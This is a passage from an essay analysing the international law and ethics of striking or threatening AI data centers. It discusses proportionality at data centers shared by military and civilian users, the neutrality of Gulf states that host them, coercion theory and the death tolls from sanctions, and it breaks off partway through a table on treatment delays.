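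The fear that a laboratory will lose control of its AI fits this test worst, because a system that nobody controls does not contribute to anyone's military action. Extreme recklessness was the best moral reason for stopping the empty desert project, but it does not make the building a military objective. A government that bombed the building for that reason would need another legal argument, even if the attack hurt no one.

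### Do the civilian servers count?

Many data centers serve both soldiers and civilians. Lawyers mostly agree that if one part of an indivisible building is a military objective, the whole building is. They disagree about how to treat the civilian parts when judging proportionality and precautions, and Just Security describes two views.

Suppose a data center has 10,000 servers, of which an army uses 500. On the view that Just Security attributes to the United States and Israel, the other 9,500 are part of the target, so burning down the building would not count as collateral damage to them. The attacker would still have to consider the people inside and anything it damages next door.

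In the ICRC's view, the 9,500 servers are still civilian property, and the attacker must weigh their loss against the military advantage. That advantage may be small if the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere. The attacker must also look for a narrower method, such as a cyberattack that cuts off only the army's access, or a strike on one hall if that would be enough.

The ICRC's view seems the better rule, since a civilian server is no less useful to its owner when a soldier rents the one beside it. Defenders of the first view can say that their rule is simple to apply, and that an attacker can't burn down one-twentieth of a building. But the ICRC's view does not forbid burning down the whole building. It only requires the attacker to count the civilian loss and judge whether the military gain justifies it.

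The ICRC's view may still protect less than this example suggests. The attacker has to count servers that it can identify as purely civilian, but Hickey and colleagues note that cloud companies may keep military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by software. If all 10,000 servers do a little work for the army, there are no purely civilian servers to count. Any remaining protection would have to come from considering the people who rely on the servers, which ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says attackers must also do.

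Moffet and Travers would protect shared sites more strongly. They argue that even if an army uses such a site, bombing it may be indiscriminate, because a bomb can't pick out the military servers. They cite the *Tallinn Manual*, under which a cyberattack on a mostly civilian data center is indiscriminate if a more focused cyber weapon would be enough. That reasoning is less convincing when no more focused weapon exists. Accepting it would also give armies a reason to put their AI on the same machines as hospital records.

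### Does a lost service count as harm?

Governments disagree about whether lost services and records count as harm. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) reviews governments' published positions on whether a cyber operation that disables a system without physically damaging it is an "attack," and whether data is an "object" that an attacker can damage.

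| Question | Yes | No | Unclear or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is disabling a system without physical damage an attack? | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Is data an object? | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Most governments have taken no position on which cyber operations count as attacks or on whether data is an object. Japan gives disabling medical institutions as an example of an attack, and Costa Rica says that encrypting data with ransomware could be one. Israel counts only operations expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. Only Israel and Denmark say that data is not an object, on the grounds that nobody can see or touch it.

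Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference with a data center that holds social security records. A hostile army uses malicious code to erase data there without physically damaging anything. On the broad reading, this is an attack, so the army may not aim it at civilian records or use code that erases civilian and military records indiscriminately. On the narrow reading, it isn't an attack, so the rule of proportionality doesn't apply. The army would only have to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which is a vaguer duty, and respect any special protections for things such as hospitals.

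A missile strike is an attack under any interpretation, but the same disagreement arises over which damage the attacker must count. Just Security calls it unsettled whether the loss of a system's function ever counts as harm in itself. Lawyers agree that mere inconvenience doesn't count. On this analysis, an attacker could ignore that people in Dubai couldn't reach their bank accounts, unless the failure led to physical harm such as severe hunger.

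Suppose a missile destroys a data center that an army was using. It kills nobody, but two million people can't use their bank accounts for two weeks, 300 small companies go out of business, and 50,000 people permanently lose the records that prove they are owed pensions. An attacker who takes the American and Israeli view of the building and the narrow view of data can count the civilian harm as zero. The harm then can't be excessive, so the strike is proportionate even if its military advantage is slight. The people who lost their pensions would not accept that this settles whether the strike was right.

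There is some reason to leave out inconvenience, since almost any attack in a city interrupts something and a commander has no sensible way to compare late paychecks with an enemy radar. Injury and death are easier to recognize and usually worse. But losing a pension is much more than an inconvenience, and the ICRC's broader reading, which includes loss of function, is closer to what proportionality means in ethics.

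Deaths from an outage count if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen them. After Anderson and Bell's study of New York, a military planner can hardly claim that deaths from a day-long blackout in a large city are unforeseeable, even though no one can predict who will die. A planner targeting a cloud site has no such study and may not know whether the servers inside belong to a hospital or a game company. Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies publicize the civilian harm an attack would cause, because an attacker must consider that information.

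### Nuclear power stations

The 1977 protocol gives extra protection to nuclear power stations, dams and dikes. Under Article 56, an army may not attack a nuclear station, even one that is a military objective, if the attack could release radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. The same protection covers other military objectives at or near the station. A data center on the station's grounds could therefore be unlawful to attack even if it was running an army's AI.

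A station loses this protection if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. A nearby military objective loses it under similar conditions. The attacker must still respect proportionality and take all practical precautions against a release.

The exception in Article 56 doesn't cover a reactor that powers a civilian AI project, because training a commercial model is not a military operation. Even if the reactor did power military AI, an attacker could usually cut the line to the data center instead. The United States rejects Article 56 and applies the ordinary rules. Under those rules, a likely meltdown would weigh very heavily against an attack, but no separate rule would ban the attack.

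### Threats of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids a state to use force, or threaten to use it, against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and the Security Council can authorize force in other cases. The United States and China can each veto an authorization, so neither is likely to get permission to bomb the other's laboratories.

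The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (1996) whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's advisory opinion has great authority but does not bind governments. It held that if using force in a given case would be illegal "for whatever reason," threatening to use it is illegal too. It gave the example of threatening force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths."

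A threat to bomb data centers unless a country abandons an AI program looks much like that example. Hendrycks and Khoja would say it is self-defense, and the Court allows a state to announce that it will defend itself lawfully. But self-defense normally requires an armed attack. Many lawyers would include an attack that is about to happen, but few would include the training of an AI system. The Security Council did not accept that argument even for Israel's raid on Osirak. If bombing an unfinished AI system would also be unlawful, a government may not threaten to do it, even if the building would be empty.

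Self-defense must also be necessary and proportionate to the armed attack, and the state must report it to the Security Council immediately. A state that sabotages a data center in self-defense therefore can't comply with the reporting requirement and keep the sabotage covert.

The Court said that whether a signal amounts to a "threat" depends on various factors. Three private citizens do not make a threat in this sense by publishing a strategy paper, but a government might well make one if it adopted their escalation ladder, which includes missile strikes, as policy.

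The lower steps of escalation are easier to justify legally. Spying is not a use of force, and covertly spoiling a training run may not be one either if nothing breaks, though it could violate the rule against interfering in another country's affairs. The ban on threats of force is strictest for missile strikes, even though a sabotaged model that ends up in a hospital could hurt more people than a missile fired at an empty building.

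### Does the law agree with the Wrongful Intentions Principle?

The Court's rule resembles the Wrongful Intentions Principle, since both condemn something that comes before an act because the act itself would be wrong. But the principle concerns what a government intends, while the Court was considering what a government declares. A president who bluffs about an unlawful strike therefore makes an illegal threat without having the wrongful intention, and the reverse is true of one who plans the strike in secret.

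The International Court of Justice's opinion has no exception like Kavka's for threats that prevent a much greater harm. According to the court, no government, including those that defended deterrence, told it that a state may threaten force that would be illegal to use. Those that defended deterrence could defend nuclear threats as Quinlan did, by maintaining that some uses of the weapons would be permissible. Quinlan attributed to the American bishops the position that a government may keep the deterrent but hardly ever use it. That position would be hard to defend in this court if the deterrent includes a threat.

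The judges concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but they could not say whether it would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defense, with a state's survival at stake. *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* reports that only seven of the fourteen judges supported this conclusion, and that the president's casting vote decided it.

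The judges were unsure whether using the weapons could be lawful in such a case, but if using them was unlawful, threatening to use them was too. Their uncertainty therefore does not help Kavka. A government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would destroy it might quote the passage about survival, but would still have to show that it was acting in self-defense.

There is a practical reason for the law to be stricter than Kavka. He described a defender who is right about the danger and about what will prevent it. A legal rule also has to cover governments that are wrong about both, and a government that makes a threat usually believes its threat will keep the peace.

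### Threats meant to terrorize civilians

During an armed conflict, Article 51 of the 1977 protocol also bans acts or threats of violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. This article, which appears in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, is separate from Article 51 of the Charter. A threat against cities would be unlawful even if the government argued that the ban on terror did not apply because its primary purpose was to restrain the enemy's leaders and public terror was only the means. The same article forbids attacks on civilians, and under the Court's rule a government may not threaten an illegal use of force.

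The ban on terror can be hard to apply, as Iran's warning in March 2026 to stay a kilometer away from banks shows. An attacker must warn civilians when it can, so the law may require such a warning. But a warning doesn't turn an ordinary bank into a military objective. If Iran had no lawful reason to hit the banks, it was threatening an unlawful attack, and if it mainly wanted to frighten the people who used them, it was also breaking the ban on terror. A similar warning about a remote data center would frighten far fewer people, because hardly anyone goes near one.

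## What is owed to a third country that hosts a rival's data centers?

The people in Abu Dhabi whose banking apps stopped working in March 2026 lived in a country that said it was not in the war. Cloud companies build where land and electricity are cheap, so an army that rents computing may depend on machines in countries that have stayed out of its wars. UNIDIR warned in April that an enemy trying to cut off such an army might attack places far from the fighting. A government that adopted MAIM could likewise be tempted to attack a site such as Stargate UAE.

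### The rules of 1907

A country is neutral if it stays out of a war between other countries. The main treaty on a neutral country's rights and duties on land is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), or Hague Convention V. It makes neutral territory inviolable. Warring states may not move troops or supplies across that territory, and the neutral government must not let them. If their soldiers enter anyway, the government must intern them. It may also resist violations by force without joining the war.

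A neutral government may keep its ties with the warring states. For example, it may let its companies sell weapons to either side, as long as any restrictions it imposes apply to both.

The convention also covers the communications technology of its time:

- A warring state may not put up a radio station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces.
- It may not use a station it built there before the war, if the station serves purely military purposes and has never been open for public messages.
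- A neutral government does not have to stop a warring state from using cables, telephones or radio equipment that belong to the neutral state, to companies or to private individuals.

The convention applies only if every warring state has joined it, and Kudrin (2026) points out in *The U.S.-Iran War* that the Gulf states never did. Many scholars think its main rules bind all countries anyway, as customary international law.

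### Is a data center more like a radio station or a telephone cable?

A data center that an army builds on neutral soil for its own use closely resembles the forbidden radio station. A commercial site that rents servers to banks, taxi companies and armies is more like a telephone network. If that comparison holds, the Emirates had no duty to keep the American military off Amazon's servers.

Kudrin reads the rule about stations built before the war as covering military use in general. The treaty's wording is narrower and would probably not cover a site open to paying customers.

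But a cable only carries messages, while a data center can store an army's intelligence for years and run AI that picks targets from it. Hosting one for an army is more like renting an office to its planning staff, which a neutral government could hardly allow.

Governments disagree too. CCDCOE's *Neutrality*, a survey by a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, collects their published positions. The United States generally considers it lawful for a warring state to use publicly available communications networks. France accepts that data may pass through a neutral country, but says the neutral government must prevent warring states from using digital infrastructure on its soil for other purposes. The Czech Republic makes an exception only for open networks such as the internet. It adds that the owner's nationality is irrelevant, so an American company's building in Dubai would be as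 neutral as an Emirati one. Israel doubts that the rule that neutral territory is inviolable applies to cyber operations. None of the positions quoted in the survey mentions an army that rents AI.

### Were the Gulf states neutral?

Saudi Arabia told Iran a month before the war that it would not let anyone use its territory or airspace to attack Iran. Kuwait and the Emirates made similar promises, and the Emirates also ruled out logistical support. All three said they were not parties to the conflict.

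All three also host American forces, as do Qatar and Bahrain. Al Udeid in Qatar is the regional hub of US Central Command, and the US Fifth Fleet is based in Bahrain. Redaelli and Bultrini (2026) argue in *Gulf States and Iran* that formal neutrality was not a realistic option, because a neutral government would have had to close the bases and intern the American troops. Lottaz thinks in *Gulf Limbo* that the Gulf monarchies gave up neutrality long before the war by tying themselves closely to the American military.

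A country that isn't neutral doesn't automatically become a party to the war. Redaelli and Bultrini place the Gulf states in a middle category called non-belligerency. Italy and Germany were in this category in 2003, when they let American forces use their bases and airspace for the invasion of Iraq. What Iran may do to such a host depends on what the host does. Redaelli and Bultrini assume that the American and Israeli campaign was illegal, as most international lawyers have concluded.

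| What the host country does | What Iran may do in response |
|---|---|
| Closes the bases and enforces its neutrality | Use no force on its territory |
| Lets US forces use the bases for support, but not to launch attacks | Demand compensation and suspend treaty obligations, but use no force |
| Lets US forces launch attacks from the bases | Strike those bases, as far as self-defense requires |
| Takes part in the attacks itself | Use force in self-defense against the host country |

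It is unclear which row fits the Gulf states. Just Security's *Aggression by the United States and Israel, Misdirected Self-Defense by Iran* (2026) accepts, based on evidence from the war's first days, that no attacks had come from their territory. Redaelli and Bultrini, writing in May, thought the bases had played more than a passive role, though public information did not always show where a strike was launched. They say that even in the third row, attacking anything other than the bases would need a much stronger justification.

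Anthony (2026), in *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence*, is more sympathetic to Iran. She argues that a host may hand over so much control of a base that a strike on it is mainly an attack on the United States. Whatever its merits for Al Udeid, this argument doesn't extend to Amazon's buildings, because Amazon is a company doing business under Emirati law and the Emirates gave up no sovereignty by letting it build there.

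The strikes on the data centers may also have changed the legal position of the countries they hit. Just Security argues that Iran's attacks on targets with no American forces in them began an armed conflict between Iran and the Emirates, and another between Iran and Bahrain. Redaelli and Bultrini address a different question, whether hosting the bases made these countries parties to the war. Being bombed can draw a country into a war whatever it did beforehand. Austria's published position, in the CCDCOE survey, is that a neutral state's duties lapse once it suffers an armed attack. If so, Iran could not bomb the Emirates and then object that they had stopped acting as a neutral.

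UN Security Council *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, adopted on March 11, called Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan a breach of international law and affirmed the right of self-defense against those attacks. It did not mention the American bases or the American and Israeli attack that had started the war.

### When may a warring state help itself?

If one side is using neutral territory and the neutral government can't or won't stop it, the traditional law of neutrality lets the other side act, which lawyers call self-help. A manual on air and missile warfare that Kudrin quotes allows self-help only if the violation is serious and there is no "feasible and timely alternative." Even then, the injured side may use no more force than it needs to end the violation.

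The UN Charter limits force more strictly than the traditional law of neutrality does, and it overrides earlier treaties that conflict with it. The British military manual says the Charter has largely superseded that law. Some lawyers think self-help survives within the limits of self-defense. On that view, Iran could strike a building from which its enemy was directing attacks, but not one that only earned money for an American company.

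Even if American officers had been using AI on servers in Abu Dhabi to choose targets in Iran, Iran could have justified its strikes as self-help only if it had good evidence of this. It would also have had to ask the Emirates first to stop this use of the servers, unless there was no time. Iran's own explanation of the strikes suggests that it had no good evidence that this was happening.

Self-help is even less useful to a government that wants to stop a dangerous training run in peacetime, because the law of neutrality applies only during a war between states. If China bombed an OpenAI project in Abu Dhabi before any war had begun, it would need to claim self-defense, though the Emirates had not attacked it.

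### Israeli files in a Dutch data center

In August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in the Netherlands. DutchNews.nl's *Israel used Microsoft’s Dutch data centre for mass surveillance* (2025) repeats their figure of 11,500 terabytes of military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It identifies the site as Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam.

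*Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use* (Arab News, 2025) reports that the Dutch foreign minister said he did not know what was on the servers. Microsoft said it did not know either. This was awkward for the Netherlands, which had declared in 2019 that protecting its neutrality in cyberspace would take "constant vigilance" and a "permanent scanning capability." But a government that inspected every customer's files would be running its own surveillance program. Austria makes a similar point and limits a neutral government's duty to activities it knows about or should have known about.

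On September 25, seven weeks after The Guardian's report, Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) confirmed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands. He said Microsoft had relied on its own business records without opening the ministry's files, and acknowledged that The Guardian had sources Microsoft could not consult.

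The public evidence of military use was therefore much better for the Netherlands than it has ever been for Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and publicity ended at least some of that use. That is a good reason to think a warring state should usually complain before it attacks. The case is a limited model, though, because seven weeks is a long time for a country under bombardment. Microsoft also acted because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it might well have kept serving an army that used the same servers to plan ordinary air strikes.

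### Consent

Even if a strike on a data center in Dubai were legal, someone living nearby could fairly ask why she should be in danger. Soviet civilians had little say in what Moscow did, but it was at least their own government. An Indian accountant in Dubai is a citizen of neither the country the attacker wants to restrain nor the country where the bomb would fall. About nine in ten people in the Emirates are expatriate workers. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* gives that figure for the whole Gulf, but it is far too high for Saudi Arabia.

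Dworkin's test about moving civilians out of danger doesn't help the accountant much, since it would not protect the Swiss from his missile shield either. To justify endangering her, an attacker has to show that something weakens her claim to be left alone.

Her host government did choose a side in one sense. Soliman (2026) reports in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together plan to build 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said in May that his country was "all in on American tech." To get American chips, the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to give up Chinese equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later published a list of 29 technology targets, and G42 was one of only two non-American companies on it.

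But the Emirates did not agree to join an American war by buying American chips, and had publicly refused to take part in one. Even if the government had agreed, it could have given up only its own claims, such as compensation for a damaged ministry, and could not have consented to its residents' deaths on their behalf. The accountant accepted a job, and perhaps some risk of living in a dangerous region, but she did not agree to let anyone use her safety to put pressure on Washington.

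### Profit

The Gulf states expected to make a lot of money from AI, and someone who profits from a wrong may owe something to its victims. If a landlord discovers that his tenants have been using their flat to plan burglaries, the victims might reasonably ask him for the rent, but they may not burn down the building with other tenants inside.

Under the similar rules that Redaelli and Bultrini describe for a host that merely helps, Iran could claim compensation or suspend a trade agreement, but not use force. Profit is therefore a fairly good reason to make a data center's owners lose money, but a bad reason to endanger people nearby. Most of the profit goes to governments, investors and technology companies, while a taxi driver in Abu Dhabi gets little of it and may lose a week's income when the app stops working.

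### Knowledge

A person who knowingly helps an attacker has less to complain about than one whom the attacker deceived. Similarly, under the law of state responsibility, a state that helps with another state's wrongful act shares responsibility only if it knew the circumstances when it helped.

Responsible Statecraft argues that the AI deals contained "a military logic never fully disclosed" to the Gulf states, and that Washington did not consult them before the war. It treats American military use of the Amazon sites as established. Just Security and UNIDIR found no public evidence of such use, so it is hard to assess the claim that the hosts were not fully informed. If no army was using the buildings, there was nothing to disclose, and Iran had no good reason to hit them. If the American military was using them secretly, the United States wronged its hosts by exposing them to attack without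 asking, but the residents would be no more to blame than if there had been no military use.

The governments are harder to excuse. They knew about the bases, and if they know their cloud provider also serves the Pentagon, they can ask what it will run on their territory and write the answer into the contract.

### Hostages to someone else's government

A rival's interests can also be easiest to reach in a third country. Iran could not bomb a data center in Virginia, but it could reach the Emirates, just across the Gulf. If its aim was to frighten investors and make Gulf rulers plead with Washington, as RUSI's analysts partly suggest, Gulf residents were hostages in Schelling's sense, except that the government under pressure was not their own. Al-Monitor's *UAE says its energy exports will not be 'held hostage' by Iran* (2026) quotes an Emirati presidential adviser using the same word about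 his country's oil and trade.

Such a threat may also be a weak deterrent, because a government usually cares less about foreign civilians than about its own. Gulf governments had reportedly lobbied Washington against the war, but the United States attacked Iran anyway. Threatening people whom the other side is willing to put at risk is as morally objectionable as taking hostages, and it is less likely to deter.

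### Asking the host first

The host government can turn off a data center's electricity without hurting anyone, which a distant rival can't do. A rival that fears an AI project in Abu Dhabi therefore has an alternative to bombing it, and owes the Emirates its evidence, a clear request and time to act. The rival may be reluctant to reveal how it got the evidence, but the people a strike would endanger have a strong claim to be spared that risk.

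If the Emirati government saw convincing evidence that a project might kill people everywhere and still refused to stop it, it would share responsibility for the danger. Destroying the data center while it was empty would then be easier to justify. People living nearby would have had no part in the refusal, so the attacker would still owe them a warning and as much care as it could manage.

The attacker would probably owe compensation too. The 1907 convention lets a warring state take railway cars from a neutral country if absolutely necessary, but it must return them as soon as possible, and the convention provides for payment. Lawyers have not generally extended this to accidental damage, and an American representative told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that neutrals had never been able to expect to escape all the effects of war. But a government that attacked a data center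 in a neutral country would be causing the damage deliberately. If the project's owner had hidden the danger from the host country, the owner should pay a share of the compensation.

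## Is it better to threaten a nation's prosperity than its people's lives?

A threat to make people poorer seems an obvious improvement on McNamara's threat to kill tens of millions of Soviet civilians. If an attacker destroys a data center, the owner loses some chips and the country loses some of the growth it hoped for, but everyone survives. The attacker can also compensate the owner, which is another reason to think that destroying AI capacity is fairly mild.

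The loss could still be large, because MAIM would delay benefits that its own supporters expect. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could bring medical breakthroughs and economic growth, and they also expect mutual sabotage to postpone superintelligence. They don't want the standoff to last for decades, and they hope governments eager for the benefits will become more open about their projects.

### Threats and withheld benefits

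Most people think it is worse to take something from someone than to refuse to give it to her. Philosophers of coercion have tried to explain the difference, mostly starting from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion." In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, one party coerces another when it credibly says it will make an action less attractive and the other refrains at least partly for that reason. Successful deterrence fits this description.

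An ordinary offer has much the same form as a threat. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick tells them apart by comparing the proposal with a baseline, which is how things would normally go for the person without it. If she refuses, the robber will leave her worse off than the baseline, and the company won't.

But "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick would use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one.

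Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is still the standard work, relies mostly on the moral baseline, though he thinks no single baseline is right in some cases. By his usual test, a threat proposes to leave someone worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and it coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, illustrates his approach with a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. The proposal looks like an offer because the swimmer would otherwise drown, but it is also a threat if the man has a duty to rescue him anyway.

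Suppose the United States refuses to sell China advanced chips unless China gives up an AI project. If China has no right to American chips, the refusal withholds a benefit. If a Chinese hospital has already paid for the chips, the refusal takes away something it is owed. If an American missile destroys chips the hospital already owns, the hospital has less than it had before and less than it is entitled to.

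This also helps with the argument over whether MAIM is "coercive," as Rehman and colleagues called it. By Wertheimer's usual test, the answer depends on whether the builder has a right to build. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that other philosophers define the word without moral terms, so a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces people legitimately. MAIM is plainly coercive in this sense, but that doesn't make it wrong.

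### Something people have, or something they might have had

Suppose a woman has a disease with no known cure, and a rival destroys an AI project that would have found one in three years. The rival has arguably taken something from her, even though she never had the cure and is no worse off than she was the day before.

People can be wronged by losing a benefit they had no right to. Suppose a charity sends a ship full of medicine to a poor country. The patients there may have had no right to the gift, but someone who sinks the ship wrongs them as well as the charity. Refusing to help people is different from stopping somebody else from helping them. To capture this difference, the philosopher David Zimmerman proposed using as a baseline the situation a person would be in if the party making the proposal weren't interfering. By that measure, the woman has lost her chance of a cure.

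A government that doesn't export its own chips is more like a charity that decides not to send a ship. The comparison fits less well if the government also presses other countries not to sell theirs.

The strength of the woman's complaint also depends on how dangerous the project is. If a factory is poisoning a town's water, its workers have no right to keep it open to save their jobs, though they can reasonably ask for help finding new ones. Likewise, nobody is entitled to a cure that comes from a process with a serious chance of killing everyone. If the rival only fears falling behind, her complaint is much stronger. In either case, she could ask the rival to spare as much of the medical research as possible.

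### Sanctions as a siege

The best evidence on whether economic harm is mild comes from sanctions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* distinguishes sanctions that work by economic pressure from those that directly deny a government the resources for its policy. An arms embargo can work without making ordinary people poorer, but a ban on nearly all trade usually works, if at all, by making the whole country poorer until the government gives in.

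*Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"* (Gordon, 1999) argues that broad sanctions are a modern form of siege. In a siege, the army and the rulers eat first, so hunger kills the very young, the old and the sick, who have the least influence over the war. Gordon thinks sanctions on a whole economy spread harm in the same way.

She also argues that double effect can't excuse this harm. A raid on a military base succeeds as well if the nearby school survives. But people say broad sanctions have failed when they don't disrupt the economy, so the economic damage is a means to the sanctions' goal. This is close to Walzer's objection to Ramsey, who counted on civilian deaths to deter while calling them side effects.

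Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers compared sanctions to a court's seizure of someone's assets, and war to the death penalty. Gordon answers that it matters how much is left after the seizure. Losing $1,000 might annoy a family with $50,000 in stocks, but it might leave a poor family without heating for the winter.

Gordon exempts "smart" sanctions, such as freezing leaders' foreign bank accounts, from her argument. She also treats South Africa differently, because much of the black population explicitly supported the sanctions that hurt it. In *More Ethical than Not* (1999), the political scientist George Lopez replied that sanctions as such were not unethical, and that bad design and poor execution were to blame where they had gone wrong. That is a fair defense of narrow sanctions, but a weaker one of sanctions meant to hurt the whole population.

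### How many children died in Iraq?

Gordon relied heavily on the example of Iraq, which came under sweeping United Nations sanctions after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. She cited an estimate that the sanctions had killed 237,000 children under five. A higher figure, 500,000, became famous, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats it.

The larger number comes from a 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government. *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (2000) reports that interviewers questioned 23,105 women in the south and center of the country. Their answers implied that the death rate among young children had more than doubled since the late 1980s. UNICEF then calculated that if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s, half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998.

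Estimates of the death toll varied widely even before anyone discredited the survey. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraqi children's health, cites one estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 deaths from the war and sanctions together, and another of no more than 68,000 for a slightly shorter period.

According to Dyson and Cetorelli, Saddam Hussein's government rigged this survey. In announcing their paper, LSE (2017) quoted them calling the result a "masterful fraud." The figure of 500,000 should no longer be used.

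The correction doesn't show that sanctions were harmless. Iraq had imported about 70 percent of its food, and the government quickly started a rationing system, which probably saved many lives. A writer for ZNetwork cites a later survey in which Iraq's child death rate fell only from 49 per 1,000 in the early 1990s to 41 in the early 2000s, while Saudi Arabia's fell from 44 in 1991 to 26 in 1998. He calculates that if Iraq had kept pace with Saudi Arabia, more than 100,000 fewer children would have died.

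His figure is arithmetically plausible. Iraq had roughly 750,000 births a year, so an average gap of 12 deaths per 1,000 births would mean 9,000 deaths a year, or 108,000 over twelve years. But Saudi Arabia had not just fought two wars, so it is an optimistic baseline for Iraq. There may have been few extra child deaths compared with Iraq's own past, but very many compared with the progress Iraq might have made.

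### Sanctions and death rates in 152 countries

Iraq is only one case, but Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (*The Lancet Global Health*), used data from 152 countries between 1971 and 2021 to compare each country's death rates in years with and without sanctions. They allowed for worldwide trends and for differences in income, schooling, democracy and war.

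Governments often impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, which makes the effect of the sanctions hard to isolate. To address this, Rodríguez and colleagues gave more weight to countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They also checked whether death rates had started to rise before the sanctions began, and found that they had not. Finally, they used UN voting records to predict which countries the US and EU would sanction, reasoning that a country's foreign policy shouldn't directly affect its children's health.

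One study found that sanctions raised the death rate by about 9 percent for children under five and 2 percent for people aged 60 to 80. Unilateral sanctions, meaning those the United States or the European Union imposed without the UN, caused an estimated 564,258 deaths a year from 2012 to 2021, with an uncertainty range of 367,838 to 760,677. The study estimated battle deaths at about 106,000 a year.

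The margin of error on these numbers doesn't cover the possibility that the method itself is wrong. A government that quarrels with Washington may also run its economy badly, and the statistical controls may not fully separate the harm done by sanctions from the harm done by bad management. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant effect from UN sanctions, but they warn that this doesn't prove there is none. In *Beyond national resilience*, Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025) accept the study's main finding but note that earlier research found UN sanctions more harmful than American ones.

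Iran fits the results poorly. It has lived under some of the world's longest and broadest sanctions, but in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, Majdzadeh (2026) sees no clear break in Iranian life expectancy when the sanctions changed. He suspects that the health system and families absorbed much of the damage, because there is better evidence of medicine shortages and interrupted treatment.

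The Center for Economic and Policy Research, where Weisbrot works, funded the study. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* had earlier criticized another paper he co-wrote, on sanctions and deaths in Venezuela, for using a method unfit for its purpose. That criticism doesn't apply to the 2025 study, which uses different methods and far more data. The exact toll is doubtful, but the true number is unlikely to be close to zero.

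Withdrawing a benefit can kill people, though most people would not call it an attack. Think Global Health describes a study of 88 cases in which donors cut aid to poorer countries for political reasons. Deaths of children under five rose by an average of 3.6 percent, and deaths of mothers by 6.4 percent.

A strike on AI facilities would do a very different kind of economic harm from sanctions. Sanctions kill mainly by reducing public revenue and imports of food and medicine, often in countries with little to spare. If a missile destroyed $50 billion worth of chips in the United States, the loss would be less than 0.2 percent of the country's annual output, and nobody would starve. The comparison with a siege would be apt only if people lost something they need to live.

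### How much do people depend on AI?

Many institutions use AI. According to the US health department, 71 percent of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient records in 2024, for example to spot patients who were getting worse. The Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator found the same year that 75 percent of financial firms used AI. American federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024. But in mid-2025, only about 9 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and the current ones are surely higher.

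An organization can use AI without depending on it. A hospital that loses a program for predicting missed appointments will suffer only slight disruption. The British financial firms rated only 16 percent of their AI uses as highly important, and only 2 percent of the uses made decisions with no human involved. The best measure of dependence is what happens when the service stops, but there is little evidence on that.

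Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, but in only 22 percent afterwards when they worked without it. Other things may have changed in the meantime, but the doctors had plausibly become worse at finding growths themselves. If so, a hospital that loses its AI may be worse off than before it had any.

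Employers may become dependent in the same way. A company that has replaced most of its customer service staff with AI can't quickly rehire them. The people it dismissed might welcome the chance of a job, so the loss of AI services would not hurt every worker.

Dependence can also be hard to see in advance. In February 2024 criminals disabled Change Healthcare, a company that few patients had heard of but that handled payments and insurance claims for much of the American health system. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74 percent of hospitals said the attack had affected patient care.

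MAIM mainly targets the training of new systems, which no hospital depends on yet. A finished model can run at many sites, so destroying the one where its successor is being trained would not affect current patients unless that site also runs services they use. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly to spare "everyday AI services" from sabotage. If inspections achieved this, almost all of what civilians lost would be future benefits.

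### The cost of a two-year delay

Suppose doctors would adopt a new treatment gradually over four years, after which it would prevent 200,000 deaths a year. A strike on an AI project delays the treatment by two years. The table shows the deaths prevented each year, in thousands.

| Year | On time | Two years late | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
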